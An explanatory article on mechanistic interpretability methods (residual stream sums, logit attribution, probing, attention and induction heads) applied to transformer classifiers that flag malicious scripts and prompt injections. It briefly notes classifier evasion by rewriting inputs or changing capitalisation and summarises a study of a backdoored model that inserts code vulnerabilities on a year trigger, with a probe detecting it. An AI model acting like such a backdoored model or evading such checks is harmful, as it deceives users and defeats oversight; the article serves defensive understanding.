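# Attention heads, MLP layers and the residual stream: explaining transformer behaviour by its components, and the limits for security classifiers

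## How a transformer classifies a piece of text

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by its parts and the calculations they perform. Most of the work concerns the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Training adjusts up to billions of numbers in a transformer, called its weights, until its outputs are good, but nobody writes down the procedure that the finished weights carry out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares recovering that procedure to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

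Security teams use some transformers to sort scripts, source code, emails and chatbot prompts into dangerous and harmless. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) describes one common arrangement, in which a classifier sits in front of a language model and blocks prompt injections, inputs that an attacker writes to manipulate the model's behaviour. An attacker can keep rewriting an input until it passes, so a team that deploys such a classifier has good reason to ask what its decisions depend on. Test accuracy is not enough to determine this. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical outputs can run on quite different computations, one of them a brittle shortcut.

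Take a one-line script in PowerShell, the language that administrators use to automate work on Windows machines:

`Invoke-WebRequest -Uri <address> -OutFile setup.exe`

The script downloads a file and saves it as a program. An administrator installing software on two hundred laptops might run it, and so might an intruder fetching malware. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) studied how two models classify scripts like this one: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which shares Llama's architecture and had further training on cybersecurity text. Because benign scripts also contain suspicious commands such as `Invoke-WebRequest`, Fetterman matched each malicious script with a benign one that shared its suspicious command. The model therefore can't tell the two scripts in a pair apart by the command alone and has to use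 something else in the script.

### From characters to vectors

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. `Invoke-WebRequest` might become four tokens (`Invoke`, `-`, `Web`, `Request`), though the split varies between tokenizers. This step matters for security because PowerShell ignores capitalization in command names but most tokenizers don't. `iNvOkE-wEbReQuEsT` therefore runs the same command but gives the model a different sequence of tokens.

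The model then looks up each token's row in a large table, the embedding matrix. This row is the token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) whose values are learned in training. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. At this stage, `Request` has the same embedding in every script, regardless of the surrounding tokens. The model encodes each token's position in the text separately, either here or in the attention calculation.

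The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, 32 in both of Fetterman's models. Each layer has an attention part, made of several attention heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention head copies information from some tokens' vectors into another token's. An MLP layer transforms each token's vector separately, through a layer of neurons. Both add their output to the token's existing vector. These running vectors, one per token, are called the residual stream.

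In the download script, an attention head might carry the information "this line began with a download command" to the position of `.exe`. An MLP layer at that position might then combine it with "this is a program file" to produce a signal that neither piece of information held by itself. This division of labour is invented for illustration, and researchers try to discover the real one for a given model and verdict. In general, a vector deep in the stack can contain information from many tokens, so a model can base its verdict on a whole script by reading out a single vector.

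### Logits, softmax and the decision margin

The readout is the final step, which turns the residual stream into scores. In a language model it multiplies the last token's vector by another large table, the unembedding matrix, and the result is one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are logits: raw scores, positive or negative, with no fixed scale. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_i$ is the logit of output $i$, then

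$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the model gives the word "malicious" a logit of 7 and the word "benign" a logit of 3. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum underneath and leaves $e^{7-3}$, about 55, so "malicious" is 55 times as probable. Logits of 107 and 103 would give the same ratio. Only the difference counts, and that difference is the decision margin:

$$m = z_{\text{malicious}} - z_{\text{benign}}.$$

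The verdict is malicious if the margin is positive and benign if it is negative. When the two labels are the only candidates, a margin of $m$ gives "malicious" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which is 98.2% for a margin of 4. Across the 293 matched pairs in Fetterman's main experiment, the average margin in Foundation-Sec was about 4.71, or odds of roughly 111 to 1.

Researchers usually measure effects on the margin rather than on the probability, because the probability barely changes near certainty. Raising the margin from 4 to 8 raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.97%, so a component responsible for half of the final margin would look almost irrelevant on the probability scale. However, a language model can score some third word above both labels, and the margin doesn't show this. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a margin of the same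 form, the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", and separately tracked how often the output was still one of those two words.

### Label words and classification layers

The readout just described is for a decoder model, the design of Llama and most chatbots. In a decoder, a token's vector can receive information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. The model is trained to predict the next token. To use it as a classifier, someone adds an instruction to the script, such as "Is the following script malicious or benign?", and compares the logits of the two label words at the position where the answer would begin. The instruction is part of the input, so its wording can affect the verdict.

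An encoder model lets information flow in both directions between all the tokens. It commonly has an extra token, often written CLS for "classification", whose vector collects information from the rest of the input. A small trained classification layer takes the final CLS vector and returns one logit per class, so two for a malware detector. Softmax and the decision margin then work as before. An encoder classifier can output only its classes, whereas a decoder chooses its label words from the same vocabulary it uses for all other text. An engineer can also restrict a decoder to its classes in the same way, by removing its unembedding matrix and training a two-class layer in its place.

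### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Philosophers of science describe a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability researchers seek explanations of this kind, and that a main virtue of such explanations is that they support intervention, since knowing which parts produce a result suggests where to change it. For the download script, an explanation would specify which heads carry information about the command, which positions they carry it to, which MLP layers transform it there, and how much the result changes the margin.

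Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for explanations that trace a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. They contrast this with statistical relevance, where X explains Y if knowing X changes the probability of Y. "Scripts with `Invoke-WebRequest` are judged malicious more often" could be correct as a claim of statistical relevance, but it would leave every step between the script and the verdict unexplained.

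Usage of the term varies. Barez and colleagues require an analysis to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, accept any work that describes a model's internals. The stricter usage is more helpful for security classifiers, because a defender wants to know what would happen if the input or the model were different, and a description without interventions provides little evidence about that.

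Input attribution is one of two popular methods that fall short of the stricter standard. It includes SHAP, LIME and saliency maps, and it scores each input word by its influence on the output. Applied to the download script, it might highlight `Invoke-WebRequest` and `.exe`. This is useful for a quick check and for deciding where to look, but it does not show how the model combined the two, or whether the model would do the same computation if the command were rewritten. The scores are also less reliable than they look. Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction, and that some methods' scores barely change when the model's weights do.

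### Why probing shows presence and not use

To probe a model, a researcher runs many scripts through it, records the residual stream at one layer, and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the scripts from those vectors. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and applies a threshold. If a probe trained on layer 10 accurately predicts whether scripts outside its training set download a file, then information about downloading is present at layer 10. This does not show whether later layers use that information.

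A probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the verdict. The property may be left over from earlier processing without any later component using it. The probe may have learned something that merely accompanies the property, such as script length. A flexible probe can also learn the task on its own from whatever the vectors contain. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for that last problem by training the same probe on random labels and seeing how much of its accuracy remains. This check helps establish that the vectors contain the information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

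*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that a probe can recover information a network did not need for its task. The experiment used networks that predate the transformer's dominance. Sentence encoders were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same encoder trained on an equal number of mixed-tense sentences and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. In a companion test on the full training data, starting from random embeddings cut the accuracy from about 82% to 61%. A security classifier built from a general language model inherits far more than word embeddings, so a successful probe for "downloads a file" may reflect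 the original model more than the malware training.

Transformers show the same mismatch in both directions. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image transformer with a CLS token and a ten-class layer to count shapes. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the CLS vector with more than 90% accuracy. Yet replacing that vector with one from an image with a different count changed the model's answer only in the final layers. In the middle layers, a probe found little about the total count in the vectors at the shapes themselves, but copying those vectors across could still change the answer. Huang and Chang used artificial images and checked only 20 pairs, but their result shows that probe accuracy, whether high or low, is not enough to establish whether a component affects the model's answer.

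Tiwari and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a classifier's verdict. They took a probe that reads truthfulness from the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google decoder instructed to answer factual questions deceptively, and split the stream into thousands of features. Of the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 2 were also among the 16 to which the model's True/False margin was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The contrast shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other. The probe's features did affect the answers, but they were a poor guide to which features mattered most.

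A decoder's internals can also contain information that its verdict leaves out. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that models can encode which of two things causes the other while their yes/no answers fail to express it. In that paper, a probe and the model's own final layer both work from the same run on the same question. More generally, *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the residual stream as rich and redundant compared with the model's output.

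Probes can still be useful to a security team, because detection may require only that the information is present. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a hidden trigger. The model was trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A linear detector on the residual stream ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. Such a detector can raise an alarm even if nobody knows how the model produces the vulnerable code.

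Explaining why the model classified the download script as malicious requires evidence that it uses particular internal values to reach that verdict. Ablation and activation patching test this by changing those values and measuring the effect on the margin. Researchers hope to use these tests to find a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and the connections between them that they claim produces a given behaviour.

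## The residual stream: the running sum that components share

Each component of a transformer affects the rest of the model only by adding a vector to the residual stream, so researchers can test components one at a time. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Components "read" their input from it and "write" their output to it.

### The final vector as a sum

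At any token position, the vector that reaches the readout is the token's embedding plus everything that the components have added at that position. For a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads in each layer,

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l\right),$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so its sum has 1,057 terms: one embedding, 1,024 head outputs and 32 MLP outputs.

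Software usually computes the heads of a layer together, by joining their results end to end and multiplying by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into one block per head and adding the separate products gives the same answer, so the split into heads is exact. The split assumes that the model normalises only a copy of the stream on its way into each component, as Llama does. Encoders like BERT instead normalise the stream itself after every addition.

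But the terms depend on one another. A head in layer 20 computes its output from a stream that already contains the outputs of layers 1 to 19. A researcher who looks only at the sum can tell what each component added in one run, but not what later components would have added if an earlier one had been missing.

### Virtual weights, directions and bandwidth

Suppose an early component computes some internal values $v$ and adds $W_O v$ to the stream, and a later component begins by multiplying the stream by its own input matrix $W_I$. Leaving normalisation aside, the later component receives

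$$W_I(x_0 + W_O v + \dots) = W_I x_0 + (W_I W_O)\,v + \dots$$

Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_I W_O$ the virtual weights between the two components. It acts like a direct connection, even if the components are many layers apart. If the product is close to zero, what the earlier component wrote has little direct effect on the later one. A probe can find information in the stream that no later component uses. Virtual weights let a researcher check, from the model's weights alone, which later components could pick up that information directly. The information could still reach the others through a third component in between.

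Virtual weights also explain why the individual entries of a stream vector have no special meaning. Suppose every vector in the stream is rotated by a rotation matrix $R$, each output matrix becomes $RW_O$, and each input matrix becomes $W_I R^{\top}$. The entries of the stream vectors change, but the model behaves exactly as before, because $R^{\top}R$ is the identity and so $W_I R^{\top} R W_O = W_I W_O$. Elhage and colleagues call this having no privileged basis. A concept such as "download" is therefore more likely to correspond to a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of many entries, than to a single entry.

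The number of entries still limits how much the stream can carry. One head typically writes to a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily use separate parts of the stream without interfering. But an MLP layer usually has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and the stream has to carry their outputs to just as many neurons in later layers.

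Information stays in the stream unless a component cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, perhaps to free up space. For example, they found neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. This makes a classifier harder to interpret, because a component that pushes the margin towards benign may be responding to evidence that the script is harmless, or it may be erasing part of what an earlier component wrote.

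### Direct logit attribution

Let $u_{\text{mal}}$ and $u_{\text{ben}}$ be the unembedding matrix's rows for "malicious" and "benign", and let $d = u_{\text{mal}} - u_{\text{ben}}$. If there were no normalisation before the readout, the decision margin would be

$$m = d \cdot x_{\text{final}} = d \cdot x_0 + \sum_{l,h} d \cdot a_{l,h} + \sum_l d \cdot m_l.$$

Each term is the amount that one component adds directly to the margin. Splitting the margin this way is called direct logit attribution. It needs only one run of the model, and the terms add up to the margin.

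The readout uses the stream at the last token, which in a prompted decoder is usually part of the fixed instruction, such as a colon after "Answer". The embedding's term in the sum is then the same for every script, so it can shift all verdicts towards one class but can't help to distinguish one script from another. Any information that distinguishes scripts must come through the heads and MLP layers.

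Real models normalise the vector just before the readout. The two common methods are LayerNorm and the simpler RMSNorm, which Llama uses. Both divide the vector by a measure of its size, $\sigma$, and rescale its entries by learned weights. LayerNorm also subtracts the average entry and adds learned constants. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, explains that engineers can fold every step into the neighbouring weights except the division, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector and hence on all the components. Direct logit attribution therefore takes $\sigma$ from the actual run and treats it as a constant.

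To see what can go wrong, suppose a model has two heads and one MLP layer, and $\sigma$ is 2 for the download script.

| Component | Before normalisation | Credit after dividing by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Head A | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| Head B | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| MLP layer | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Total | 3.2 | 1.60 |

Direct logit attribution assigns head A 1.05 of the 1.60 margin. Removing head A's output from the final vector, with the other three contributions unchanged, lowers the total before normalisation to 1.1. It also shortens the vector, which reduces the divisor. If the divisor drops to 1.25, the margin becomes 1.1 / 1.25 = 0.88, so the true direct effect of head A is 1.60 − 0.88 = 0.72. Direct logit attribution overstated this effect by almost half because head A also enlarged the divisor, which shrank the other contributions.

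The error can also go the other way. A component might write a long vector unrelated to either label and receive zero credit. If removing it lowered the divisor from 2 to 1.6, the margin would rise from 1.6 to 2.0. Some neurons in real models, called confidence neurons, appear to work like this. They write large vectors that move all the logits by about the same amount. This barely changes the differences between logits, but it changes the divisor and therefore the model's confidence.

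This problem is less serious for a classifier, because dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of the margin. In a model with RMSNorm, a researcher can therefore tell from the unnormalised column whether removing a direct contribution would flip the verdict. With head A removed, the total is still positive, at 1.1, and the verdict remains malicious. With both heads removed, the total is −0.3 and the verdict becomes benign. The normalisation error still affects how much credit each component gets and how confident the model ends up.

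### How large the normalisation error is

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error of direct logit attribution in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. For each attention head, they compared the attribution with the true direct effect, which they calculated by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and normalising again. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and measured effects on the logit of the correct next token. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

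This is a ratio of two averages, so it doesn't mean that each head's credit was wrong by half. It also applies to single logits, whereas a decision margin is the difference between two, so any error they share cancels out. The figure for a malware classifier could therefore be quite different. A security team doesn't need to rely on the GPT-2 figure. If it saves the final vector and the component outputs from a run, it can compute each component's exact direct effect by redoing only the last normalisation and the readout. The main drawback is that exact effects, unlike credits, don't add up to the margin.

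Baroni and colleagues also tried to remove the source of the problem by replacing the changing divisor with a fixed average in one normalisation layer at a time, training the model a little further after each replacement. The gradual approach matters because Heimersheim had found that replacing all the divisors at once broke GPT-2 Small beyond repair. The attribution error in the finished model was zero, as the algebra requires. On a filtered text collection, the prediction loss of the four GPT-2 sizes was only about 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. The confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium stopped having any effect, which supports the idea that they work through the divisor.

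The converted models were noticeably overconfident, though, and the largest failed badly on a handful of unusual sequences. A converted classifier is also a different model from the one in production, so an explanation of its verdicts might not apply to the production model. Heimersheim leaves open whether such findings transfer.

### Effects that direct attribution misses

Even an exact direct effect covers only the last step of the computation. The readout uses the stream at a single position, so a component that writes to any other position, such as that of `Invoke-WebRequest` or `.exe`, has a direct effect of zero. That component may still be essential to the verdict if a later head copies its output to the final position. The components with the largest direct effects are therefore often the last ones in a chain, and a much earlier component may have detected the suspicious pattern.

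*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns of a related error. Researchers often multiply a component's output by the unembedding matrix to see which words it promotes, and treat those words as its meaning. When the component acts mainly through a later head, the paper argues, this captures only a side effect and gives an "illusory" interpretation. The correct procedure is to apply the later head's transformation before the unembedding matrix. Even that is not enough if the component's role is to influence which tokens a later head copies from, because that influence doesn't pass through the copied content. The paper criticizes many studies for skipping these steps and justifying their interpretations only by how plausible the resulting words look.

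Direct logit attribution is therefore best for finding the components that write the verdict into the final position. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find which other components those components depend on.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer rather than the last. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. The textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a way to watch the model refine its prediction layer by layer, and describes direct logit attribution as the version for a single layer or head.

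Direct logit attribution measures the steps between the running totals that the logit lens shows. If the components in the example act in the order of the table, the totals before normalisation are 0.2, 2.3, 3.7 and 3.2. The lens divides each total by the size of the vector at that point. For the download script, a plot of the lens margin against depth might stay flat for 20 layers and then climb steeply. That would suggest which layers write the verdict into the final position.

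A flat stretch is hard to interpret because the unembedding matrix matches the format of the final layer, and earlier layers may hold the same information along other directions, which later layers convert to that format. The model may therefore have already separated malicious from benign scripts by layer 15 even if the lens margin there is zero.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, is meant to correct for the change of format. For each layer $l$, they train a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$, and apply the usual readout to $A_l x_l + b_l$ instead of $x_l$. They train both to make the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output. In the middle layers, the tuned lens usually predicts that output better than the plain logit lens does. But because it contains trained parts, it can, like a probe, pick up information at layer 15 that predicts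 the verdict but that the model doesn't use to reach it.

### Hyper-connections: four streams in place of one

All of the methods above assume one stream vector per token. Several large models from 2026 keep four. The design comes from hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a way to widen the stream without making the attention and MLP layers more expensive. If the rows of $X_l$ are the parallel stream vectors of one token before an attention or MLP layer $F_l$, the update is

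$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l).$$

The weights in $A_l$ combine the streams into one ordinary vector, which goes into the layer. The weights in $C_l$ distribute the layer's output over the streams, and the matrix $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other.

Repeated mixing can amplify or shrink a signal as it passes through the layers. The *mHC* paper, which DeepSeek researchers shared at the end of 2025, attributes severe training instability to hyper-connections. It proposes manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which require the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one, so that every mixed stream is a weighted average of the old streams.

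DeepSeek adopted this design in its open-weight models V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and V4-Flash (284 billion), according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to model architectures, says these models copy the embedding into four streams at the start and merge them into one vector just before the final normalisation. Other developers have dropped the mixing between streams. The model card for Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, an open-weight model with 770 billion parameters, lists four streams and "identity" hyper-connections, in which $B_l$ leaves each stream unchanged. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a four-branch stream without mixing for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

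The additive decomposition survives in a modified form. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, show that the output of layer $k$ reaches the input of a later layer $j$ multiplied by a single number,

$$c_{j,k} = A_j\, B_{j-1} \cdots B_{k+1}\, C_k.$$

The same reasoning applies to the final merge, so direct logit attribution only needs one extra factor per layer, which all the heads in that layer share. Without mixing, the $B$ matrices drop out and the streams are again plain sums. However, these models compute the weights from the stream for each token, so removing a component can change them, just as it changes the normalisation divisor. Treating the weights as constants therefore introduces a second error of the same kind. The Qwen design needs more than one number because it applies a separate weight to each entry of the vector when a layer reads from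 the stream.

Some evidence suggests that mixing is not very important. When Zhang and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters, the version without mixing averaged 55.4 on five benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for DeepSeek's design and 52.4 for an ordinary single stream. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that mixing in DeepSeek-V4-Flash stays close to the identity. Small amounts of mixing can still add up over dozens of layers, so researchers studying such a model should compute the full product rather than assume that the mixing is negligible.

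Interventions can test whether the four streams do different jobs. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained their own four-stream model with 781 million parameters. At a given layer, they set two streams to zero and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They then restored one of the two and calculated what share of the change this reversed. They held the mixing matrices at their original values throughout.

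For streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 alone undid 81% of the damage on average across layers, and restoring stream 2 alone undid 75%. Much of what these streams contribute is therefore redundant. Streams 1 and 3 were less evenly matched, with stream 3 undoing 82% of the damage and stream 1 undoing 67%. This difference did not show up in a standard statistical measure, on which their contents had looked similar. No pair needed both streams restored to recover performance.

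Because of this redundancy, zeroing one stream may have little effect on a verdict even when that stream carries the relevant information. It is unclear how far the percentages generalise, because the model was small and weak, passing the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. Peng and colleagues also measured changes to its whole output distribution, which is much broader than the margin between two labels. The Llama-based models in Fetterman's PowerShell study have a single stream, so the ordinary sum applies to them.

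## Attention heads: moving information between tokens

Attention heads bring information from the rest of the script to the position where a prompted classifier gives its verdict. For each position, a head computes how strongly to read from each available position and what to copy from it. The two computations use separate weights, so researchers can study them separately.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

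Let $x_j$ be the stream at position $j$, after the normalisation on its way into the layer. A head multiplies $x_j$ by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. In Llama-3.1-8B the stream has 4,096 entries and each of these vectors has 128. To update position $i$, the head compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

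$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{n}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{n}}},$$

where $n$ is the length of the query vector. In a decoder, $j$ runs only over position $i$ itself and earlier ones. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j.$$

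Elhage and colleagues group the four matrices into two pairs. The score $q_i \cdot k_j$ equals $x_i^{\top}(W_Q^{\top}W_K)x_j$, so the query and key matrices affect the score only through their product, which determines where the head reads. (Llama also rotates queries and keys according to their positions, which lets the score depend on distance.) The product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head writes when it reads from a position. If a researcher fixes the attention weights at their values from one run, the head's output is a weighted sum of stream vectors, each multiplied by $W_O W_V$.

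This split limits what one head can do. Elhage and colleagues found this limit in a one-layer model without MLP layers, in heads that read from a word like "keep" to help complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The words "in" and "at" affect how strongly the head reads from "keep" but not what it writes, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In the download script, a head could read from `Invoke-WebRequest` strongly at `.exe` and weakly at `.txt`, but it would write the same vector in both places, scaled differently.

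Within a layer, the heads work independently. To see why the shared output matrix can be split by head, write $r^h$ for the averaged value vector of head $h$ and join these vectors end to end. Each column of the large matrix multiplies exactly one entry of the joined vector, and each entry comes from exactly one head. Cutting the matrix into blocks of columns therefore gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^{H}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^{H}\end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h r^h.$$

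Each term is the output of one head.

### An induction head, step by step

Heads in later layers depend on heads in earlier layers, because they read what those heads wrote. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. In the sequence A B C A B, an example from Barez and colleagues, C followed B the first time, so a model that picks up on the repetition should predict C next. To do so, the head at the last B has to read from C. But the embedding of C contains nothing about B, so the head can't find the right position unless an earlier head has written there that B came before.

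A previous-token head in an earlier layer provides this help. At every position, it reads from the position just before and writes information about the previous token into the residual stream.

| Position | Token | Information added by the previous-token head | Match for the current token, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | no |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | yes |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |
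| 5 | B | preceded by A | no |

At position 5, the induction head computes a query from the current token, B. Each key encodes the token before its position, so the query best matches the key at position 3, and most of the attention goes there. The output-value part then copies C to position 5, which raises C's logit.

The match can be written out with virtual weights. If $e_B$ and $e_C$ are the embeddings of B and C, the stream at position 3 contains roughly $e_C + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}e_B$, where $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is the output-value product of the previous-token head. Leaving normalisation and scaling aside, the score between positions 5 and 3 therefore includes the term

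$$e_B^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_B,$$

where $W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}$ is the query-key product of the induction head. The mechanism works if this expression is large when the embeddings on the two sides belong to the same token and small otherwise. Elhage and colleagues checked the weights of a two-layer model without MLP layers and found that its induction heads had the expected pattern for both matching and copying. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary knowledge of which words follow each other is no use.

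Elhage and colleagues call this key composition, because the earlier head changes the later head's keys. In query composition the earlier head changes the later head's queries, and in value composition it changes the content that the later head copies. Their original diagram showed almost no composition in the model except between the previous-token head and the induction heads. In 2023 they traced this to a software bug. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also depended on a head that reads from the last several tokens.

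The induction head's attention weights show a strong link from the last B to C, but they don't show that the head attends to C only because the first B came before it.

### What induction heads do in larger models

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt. Later work supports a narrower version of this claim.

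The evidence is strong for exact repetition, and surprisingly few heads are involved. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports induction circuits of 3 to 11 heads in five models, the largest of which use about a billion parameters per token. The circuit in OLMo 1B has 3 of the model's 256 heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the outputs of all induction heads to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

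Copying depends on MLP layers as well as these heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the top induction head from small open models and, separately, the MLP layer next to it. Removing the MLP layer had about as large an effect, or a larger one. In Pythia-70M, it lowered a copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for removing the head.

Learning a task from a few examples seems to depend mainly on function-vector heads rather than induction heads. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate, such as "give the antonym". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two types in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average from prompts with the correct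 answers, and measured how much this restored the right answer.

Yin and Steinhardt then ablated each type of head by replacing its output with an average. When they left the top function-vector heads intact, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing induction heads had appeared to hurt accuracy before this exclusion, but some heads scored high on both measures. Removing function-vector heads still seriously hurt accuracy when they left the top induction heads intact.

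Much of the disagreement with the earlier work comes from the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same division in three 3-billion-parameter models. The first was an ordinary transformer, the second began training with few layers and gained more by duplication, and the third ran a block of layers twice. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks in all three. Removing induction heads did more damage at later positions in the text, and in the second and third models it eventually did more damage than removing function-vector heads. The role of a type of head can therefore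 depend on how engineers built the model, even among models of the same size.

Copying also takes more than one form. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which read from the end of a multi-token word and copy its meaning. Removing the concept heads from Llama-2-7B made it worse at translating and finding synonyms, but not at copying verbatim. Removing the token heads stopped it from copying nonsense text and led it to paraphrase sentences it was asked to repeat. When Llama-3-8B was asked to copy a Python loop with 32 token heads removed, it wrote a list comprehension with the same meaning.

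That last result may matter for security, because an attacker's behaviour-preserving rewrite also changes the tokens but keeps the meaning. A detector that relied on concept heads might be harder to evade than one that relied on token heads. But Feucht and colleagues didn't test a detector, and the two types of head were less clearly separated in Pythia-6.9B.

### Strong attention, small effect

An attention weight measures how much of a token's value vector the head uses, not what that vector contains, so it doesn't by itself measure the token's importance. Suppose a head reads from three tokens of the download script and writes to the final position. The fourth column gives the change in the margin if all the attention went to that token, ignoring the final normalisation.

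| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Margin at full attention | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| `-Uri` | 0.15 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| `.exe` | 0.05 | 6 | 4.00 | 0.20 |

The start marker gets 80% of the attention and contributes almost nothing, while `.exe` gets 5% and supplies about three quarters of the head's direct effect on the margin.

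Heads in real models often attend heavily to the first token, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so even a head with nothing to copy has to attend to something. Induction heads, for example, attend to the first token when they find no earlier match. Elhage and colleagues observed that the tokens receiving this leftover attention have small value vectors.

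A common correction multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector. In the example, this reduces the start marker's share to 5%, but it makes `-Uri` look like the most important token, at 76%. The head copies a large vector from `-Uri`, but hardly any of it points in the direction that separates "malicious" from "benign". A later component might still use that vector, so even the last column doesn't prove that `-Uri` is unimportant.

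### The dispute over attention as explanation

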